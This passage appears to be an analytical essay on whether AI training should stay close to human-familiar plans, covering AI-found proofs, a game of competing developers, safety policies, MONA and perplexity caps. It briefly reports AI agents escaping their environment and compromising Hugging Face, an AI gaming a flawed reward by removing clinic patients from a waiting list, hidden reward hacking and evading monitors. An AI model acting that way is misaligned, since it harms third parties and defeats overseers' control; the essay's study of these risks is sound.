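A long record of human failure on a problem is weaker evidence than it seems that solving it requires a strange method. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a list, written two years earlier, of reasons to believe several similar conjectures. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, though the post noted that this was not mathematical evidence. Suppose 3,000 independent attempts at a problem have failed. With 95% confidence, the chance of success on each attempt is below about 1 in 1,000. The chance could still be close to that limit, and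 a policy that always succeeded would then diverge from human researchers by about 7 nats, less than for Move 37.

The Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, is a similar example. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's AI disproved it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos also solved it, often by a different route, and an Anthropic engineer called the result a "cute, simple proof". If that description is fair, researchers had missed a proof they could easily follow. But the description is Anthropic's own, and a proof may look simple only after someone has found it.

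These two cases count against a tight KL limit and in favour of judging plans by inspection. A limit based on what mathematicians were likely to produce would probably have excluded both results, while an overseer with a few days and some help could have accepted them. But that overseer would have been checking a finished proof, whereas approval-based training requires the overseer to judge each step in advance.

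The refutation also shows that an important discovery may have little immediate economic value. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. Even for 3-SAT, the formula suggests little benefit at practical sizes. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 0.97 · n. The main gain so far is knowledge, including the knowledge that many other hardness results have lost their support.

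### A proof that nobody can read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the zeros of a particular function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude.

He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof runs to 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less reading than the proof would.

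Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 100 pages a day, a reader would need almost seven years to finish it and might still not understand the argument.

The search was closer to human practice than the result was. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives Alpöge's account of steering the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds like the recombination in the second premise, with a person able to judge the general direction but not to follow the details.

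A proof can be impossible to follow because its ideas are strange or because it is too long. Each step in a Lean proof obeys fixed rules, and a trained person could check any single step. This proof is hard to follow at least partly because it has so many steps. It was only two weeks old in early December 2026, and mathematicians may yet find a short argument inside it, as they did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Until they do, nobody can say whether its central ideas are familiar.

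The result also may not have been beyond human discovery. IANS (2026) reported that another mathematician had announced a competing proof, developed through human reasoning, at about the same time. If that proof is correct, people could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, even though they could not read the one Claude helped write.

| Result | How long it had been open | Could people follow the AI's proof? |
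|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 27 years | Yes, with simpler versions after a few days |
| Unit-distance conjecture | About 80 years | Probably, if Claude's proof is as simple as Anthropic's engineer said |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | Not in its first form |

Earlier work on the same problem shows how ordinary tasks can together produce a new result. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member who was not a mathematician had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks, wrote hundreds of short programs and reviewed one another's work. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that mathematicians had proved that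 at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line, and that Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

A research group would recognise most of those activities, but would struggle to do so many of them in a day and a half. This gives some support to Carlsmith's hope that a large amount of familiar work can achieve something new, although it does not show that the decisive mathematical idea was familiar.

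The episode also shows why it is difficult to approve plans in advance. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof either. Both may have been right, since the November proof may have used other techniques. But an overseer who heard those forecasts in August, three months before the proof, would have had little reason to approve a long attempt on the hypothesis itself.

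A rule that people must understand every proof would have excluded the Riemann result in its current form and added little safety. A proof takes no action, and programs can check it whether or not anyone finds it sensible. The AI does act while searching for a proof, because it runs commands and uses computers, but a developer could restrict it to familiar commands and leave the mathematics unrestricted. Few other fields have a test comparable to Lean, the proof checker. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

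### Which work fits which side

The case for staying near human practice is strongest for routine work, such as bookkeeping, customer service, translation and software maintenance. Customers know what a good result looks like, and they lose more from an occasional strange mistake than they gain from an original approach. The AI can still be much faster and cheaper than a person. A moderate KL limit should reduce capability only slightly here, provided the reference model already does the job reasonably often.

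Unfamiliar plans have an advantage in scheduling, circuit design, algorithms and much of mathematics, because good answers are hard to find but fairly easy to check. A tight KL limit could cause a large loss of capability in this work. Judging the finished answer recovers most of the loss when a person can follow the answer, and an automatic checker can recover more when nobody can. But the checker has to test what the developer actually wants, since a timetable may satisfy every written rule and still leave a nurse with no time to eat.

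Laboratory science falls between these cases. Much of it consists of known procedures, which an AI can carry out more often and more carefully than people do. An unusual hypothesis may be worth far more than all that routine work, but researchers have to run an experiment to find out, and some experiments take years or put people at risk. An overseer might approve a small trial of a strange idea without believing it will work.

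The third premise is strongest in business strategy, law and public policy, which depend heavily on how people react. In these areas, the capability lost to the restriction is also hardest to measure, because nobody can go back and try the alternative. Neither reasoning tests nor mathematical proofs show how often a strange policy would beat a familiar one. Yudkowsky's pivotal act is hard to evaluate for the same reason. Doctors can try an unfamiliar treatment on a few patients first, but a plan to stop every dangerous AI project in the world might get only one attempt.

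## Will competition make developers loosen the restriction where it matters most?

Restricting an AI to human-familiar plans makes it only slightly less capable at bookkeeping but much less capable at finding new algorithms or strategies. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to drop the restriction when they want an AI to make such discoveries. Many people in AI safety fear that this is also the work where the restriction is most needed.

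### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The restriction costs most where AI most exceeds people, because the best plans there are the least familiar.
2. Oversight is weakest in the same places, and a mistake there would do the most harm.
3. A developer who relaxes the restriction gains the whole competitive advantage but bears only part of the harm.

If all three hold, competing developers will relax the restriction first where it matters most.

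The writer Gwern Branwen argued for a version of the first premise in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI gives answers and leaves the decisions to people, while an agent AI acts on its own. He thought agents would win customers because people are slow to act on advice. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, since an AI that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run can learn more from the same resources.

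As AI gets faster, human checking slows it by a larger factor. Suppose an agent needs 2,000 actions for a task, at two seconds each, or about 67 minutes. A person who spends three minutes checking each batch of 100 actions adds an hour, so the supervised agent takes nearly twice as long. If the next model works ten times as fast, the unsupervised agent finishes in under seven minutes, but the supervised one still needs more than an hour, about ten times as long.

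For the second premise, Farquhar and colleagues warn that an overseer may have to approve very short steps from a strongly superhuman system. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, go further, saying that an AI vastly beyond people's understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

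The third premise is a claim about incentives, which a small game can make precise.

### A game with two developers

Two developers each decide whether to keep the restriction. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one relaxes it, that developer earns 14 by taking customers from the other, who earns 5. If both relax it, each earns 8, because both have spent money competing and customers trust their products less.

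The table gives one developer's payoff under three assumptions about harm.

| Choices | No harm counted | Each relaxer pays 5 | Both pay 5 if anyone relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| This developer relaxes, rival restricts | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| This developer restricts, rival relaxes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both relax | 8 | 3 | 3 |

If harm isn't counted, each developer does better by relaxing the restriction, whatever its rival does. It gets 14 instead of 10 if the rival restricts, and 8 instead of 5 if the rival relaxes. Both therefore relax and get 8 each, though they would get 10 each if both restricted. If a developer that relaxes loses 5 for the harm it causes, each does better by restricting, whatever its rival does. It then gets 10 instead of 9 if the rival restricts, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival relaxes.

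Any charge above 4 has this effect. If the charge is below 3, relaxing the restriction is still each developer's best choice, whatever its rival does. Between 3 and 4, each developer wants to do the opposite of its rival, so one of them probably relaxes it.

A developer's decision depends on how much of the harm it bears itself. Suppose each relaxation of the restriction does 20 points of harm to the world, and the developer bears a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost customers. Each developer then bears only 2 points, and both relax the restriction. A liability law would change their decision only if it made them bear more than a fifth of the harm.

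The last column of the table describes a disaster that hurts both developers equally and gets no worse if both contribute to it. If one developer restricts, the other does best by restricting too, because that earns 10 instead of 9. If one has already relaxed, the disaster will happen anyway, and the other earns 3 by relaxing instead of 0. Both restricting and both relaxing are therefore stable outcomes, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They could keep an agreement to restrict without fines if each could see that the other was keeping it. With no harm counted, or only a small charge for it, they would also need a penalty for breaking the agreement.

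### How close the race is

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that its AI causes no disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

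Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − d, and winning that way is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) · s. The trailing team will therefore cut its safety and overtake whenever

s − d > (1 − e) · s

which rearranges to s > d/e. The safest level that keeps the leader in front is therefore

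s = d/e

If the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams mind losing half as much, so that e is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4. A leader whose lead is at least e can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, greater enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about rivals' progress can each increase the danger. A team that does not know how far ahead its rivals are may give up less safety than one that knows the race is close.

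The model supports the idea that competition erodes safety, but it doesn't show where a developer would reduce safety first, because each team has one safety level for everything it does. Real developers sell many products and can restrict one more tightly than another. The model also has a single race with a single winner, so no team can observe a small accident and become more careful.

### How much of AI's strength comes from leaving the reference

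Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces most of the habits that a KL limit would preserve. Reinforcement learning then moves the model away from them. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text at the end of the first stage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning.

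*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares OpenAI's models, and the comparison suggests how much capability the later stage can add. The figures use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
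| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the group but scored 12 points below o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

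Across the industry, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these caused the faster progress, but together with Kaplan's figures it suggests that a developer who gave up reinforcement learning would soon have fallen far behind.

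A developer loses less capability by giving up unfamiliar plans than by giving up reinforcement learning. In the experiments with repeated attempts, small models improved mostly by more reliably using methods they already had. A developer could keep much of that gain under a moderate KL limit. The first premise also fails for tasks where an AI's only advantage over people is speed, as might be true of translating contracts or updating old software.

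### What developers have relaxed so far

Mathematics is a counterexample to the second premise. AI has gone beyond people there, but a proof checker can verify an argument that nobody can read. Oversight of highly capable AI is weak only where no such check exists.

The history of the KL penalty follows the same division. Developers first dropped it in reasoning training, where the reward comes from an automatic check, while NAVER kept a fairly strong penalty for training on human preferences. In its technical report for the V3.2 model (2025), DeepSeek says it chose different penalty strengths for different subjects and got better results in mathematics with a weak penalty or none.

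This fits the view that developers drop a restriction when it reduces performance, but not the prediction that they drop it first where it matters most, because a KL penalty protects least when the reward is already reliable. Developers also had an ordinary technical reason to keep the penalty where a learned reward model supplies the score, since removing it there can produce a worse product.

Long tasks for AI agents are a harder test, because a check at the end may show that a program works without showing what the agent did along the way to other files or other people's computers. DeepSWE, a programming agent that Agentica and Together AI released in 2025, learned to repair software over many steps with no KL penalty. Its reward depended on whether the finished program passed a set of tests. Its developers therefore extended the looser method to work with weaker checks, although DeepSWE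 was a research model that operated on isolated copies of software.

The leading American companies do not appear to have published how closely they hold their agents to a reference policy during training, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have loosened this restriction more for riskier work. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In environments with faulty rewards, a restriction could prevent real harm. The report does not suggest that Anthropic had removed such a restriction or that competition caused the flaws.

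### When a developer stopped

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests that competition does not always override safety concerns. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The journalist Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, according to The Rundown AI.

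In the two-developer game, an accident like this increases the harm that a developer expects to bear itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the harm was no longer hypothetical, and some of it fell on OpenAI. But OpenAI stopped only after the accident, and a developer would have less incentive to stop if the danger came without warning.

Altman and Brockman wrote in November that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In late November, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Faisal attributes the delay to concern about AI systems improving themselves.

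Both companies gave up time, a form of alignment tax that customers never see. Neither promised to keep its next model's plans closer to human practice.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Written policies show more directly how developers think about competitors. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety measures. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

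A 2024 version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version published in April 2025, permits adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as The Rundown AI notes. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

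The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some protections for the whole industry. It says that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, because the protections do society little good if only one company applies them.

These clauses follow the logic of the last column in the game. If a rival has already made the disaster likely, one more careless developer adds little to the danger and avoids falling behind. But each company can see its rivals' carelessness more easily than their caution, so two developers who would both prefer to restrict may both relax the restriction, each believing that the other has.

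These policies cover matters such as security, testing and when to stop training, and none of them restricts an AI to human-familiar plans. They are still relevant, because a developer that will not commit to a pause on its own is unlikely to accept a permanent loss of capability unless its rivals do the same.

### Slack in a market of few firms

The argument assumes that companies can't tolerate even a small disadvantage, which would be roughly true in a market with hundreds of similar sellers and well-informed customers. But only a few companies can train the most capable models, and a large firm can survive for months with a slightly weaker product. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months before customers first used it, in Microsoft's Bing. Some optimists expect the race to settle into a comfortable oligopoly in which companies have room to be careful.

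Sceptics point out that the nuclear arms race took more than half a century and enormous political changes to calm down. AI companies also have more reason to hurry than firms in an ordinary oligopoly, since a developer may hope to use a better model to build the next one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the number of firms matters less than the gap between them, and two companies that are level have no room to slow down.

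OpenAI's own figures suggest that developers now give up more progress by waiting. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a developer that paused for six months would forgo an improvement that once took about three and a half years.

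### Safety methods that improve the product

Competition can also spread a safety method if the method makes a product better, because a developer who leaves it out loses customers. Training on human feedback spread this way, because people found the resulting models more useful as well as less offensive. Some researchers therefore recommend looking for more methods with a "negative alignment tax", meaning methods that improve a model's performance as well as its safety.

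Critics object that the usefulness and the safety may come from separate parts of the same training. Rewarding a model for helpful answers makes it more valuable to customers, while rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests makes it somewhat less valuable. A developer under competitive pressure could keep the helpfulness training and drop the refusal training. Human feedback can also hide a problem by teaching a model to avoid only the bad behaviour that people notice.

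Approval-based training might improve a product if it prevents faults that customers would eventually discover. Commenters on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA discussed whether companies would adopt it for that reason.

One commenter doubted that a company would adopt MONA to protect against a problem it could not see. He thought most AIs doing safety research would probably not engage in hidden long-term reward hacking. He advised developers to use the limited alignment tax they can accept on other measures, such as using weaker models where possible or guarding against an AI that misbehaves. He would change his mind if MONA's alignment tax were close to zero, or if researchers found good evidence of catastrophic hidden hacking that MONA could prevent.

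One of MONA's developers replied that a company might notice the benefit without having noticed the problem. For example, ordinary training might teach a programming AI to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. When faults appear months later, the company assumes that nobody could have anticipated everything. If it then tried MONA, it would see fewer faults and conclude that the new AI's code was better.

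The commenter accepted that this was plausible, but thought companies would tend to patch each fault separately and never look for a common cause. The MONA developer agreed, and added a reason he considered more important. A company that first tries MONA when a problem arises will get poor results, because it will not know how to give useful approval. If researchers have practised beforehand, it will get a much better AI on its first attempt.

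On this account, the alignment tax depends partly on when the work is done. A company in a close race has little reason to develop a method it does not yet need, and in an emergency it will find the method expensive and hard to use. Academic or government researchers could reduce the tax by practicing with the method before then.

The commenter also suggested that developers disclose more about how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot faults with a common origin. The MONA developer thought disclosure would have to be drastic to be useful, and would conflict with security and business secrecy unless it was limited to a very small group.

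### A common limit on capability

If each developer's caution depends on its rivals, an agreement could help all of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI called earlier in 2026 for an international organisation able to slow frontier development. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more specific approach.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still value competition because they think it drives progress and prevents power from concentrating. Constantin summarises the proposal in two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a developer must show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Where the first threshold is set should depend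 on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The essay does not specify where that threshold is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In the game, whether the agreement holds depends on those details. A developer that would gain 4 by relaxing the restriction will comply only if the expected penalty is above 4 or it believes it would lose more than 4 in any disaster.

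### The perplexity yardstick

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, the logarithm of a model's perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 0. A model that always gives the next token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were predicting coin tosses. Developers use pretraining loss as another name for the same logarithm, measured before reinforcement learning begins.

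In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that later training mainly puts this intelligence to use. He published the scores of OpenAI's models even though they show competitors where the company stands.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then, and models to become more aware of being tested. This directly supports the second premise, and it comes from inside a leading developer. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a specific milestone, such as finding a successor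 to methods that monitor a model's written reasoning.

Companies are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a total log-probability of −800. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, although both models predicted the passage equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop it sooner. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

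In his December reply, Kaplan welcomed the data and the idea of shared measures, but named three weaknesses in using loss as a limit. One is that loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Another is that loss is easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a developer could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside.

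*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could be highly capable without using the letter Z, but if it gave that letter zero probability, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

They also worry that developers will accumulate improvements they cannot use while the cap is in force. If the cap ends, or one company breaks it, that company could apply all of these improvements at once. The longer the others complied, the more a company would gain by breaking the cap. They still favour the cap because it would gain time and could develop into a stricter standard, and they would support it more strongly if it also limited research on better training methods.

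### Would a cap protect a restriction on plans?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a rule limits only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that people did not intend. Reinforcement learning is also the stage that moves a model away from its reference policy. A pretraining cap could therefore make developers more eager to drop a KL limit, because reinforcement learning would be the main way left to get ahead.

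The mathematics of perplexity points the same way. Averaged over human-written text,

log-perplexity = (unpredictability of the text) + KL(text‖model)

where both terms are per token. The first term is the same for every model, so a lower perplexity means a better imitation of the text's authors. A cap keeps that imitation from improving. A developer who uses the capped model as a reference policy then has a poorer picture of human behaviour, and the same KL budget excludes more plans that people do choose. OpenAI measures its scores on its own code, so they show even less about whether a model imitates human judgement in other kinds of work.

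A cap on capability after all training would do more. It wouldn't require developers to keep the restriction, but it would reduce the advantage of relaxing it. Suppose the cap lowers the payoff in the game from 14 to 11 for a developer that relaxes the restriction alone, and raises it from 5 to 8 for one that keeps it alone, because neither can get far ahead. Any charge above 1 for relaxing would then make restricting the better choice whatever the rival does. Without the cap, the charge had to exceed 4.

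A capability cap would still permit harmful plans below the limit, because it limits how well an AI can pursue a plan, not which plans it may pursue, as a restriction to familiar plans does. The AI that removed patients from a clinic's waiting list needed only a flawed reward and the freedom to exploit it, not superhuman ability.

Kaplan's alternative comes closer to protecting plans that people can recognise as sensible. According to Faisal, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If a model cannot evade its monitors, people have a chance to see a bad plan and reject it. But a developer could still reward plans that nobody understands, as long as the model did not try to hide them.

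Kaplan also proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies. They could check a restriction on plans by looking at how a developer trains its agents and whether later outcomes affect an overseer's approval. Only a few people would see the details, which would address the MONA developer's concern about secrecy. For a KL limit, the auditors would have to measure the total divergence from a fixed reference, because a company could otherwise get around the limit by repeatedly replacing the reference.
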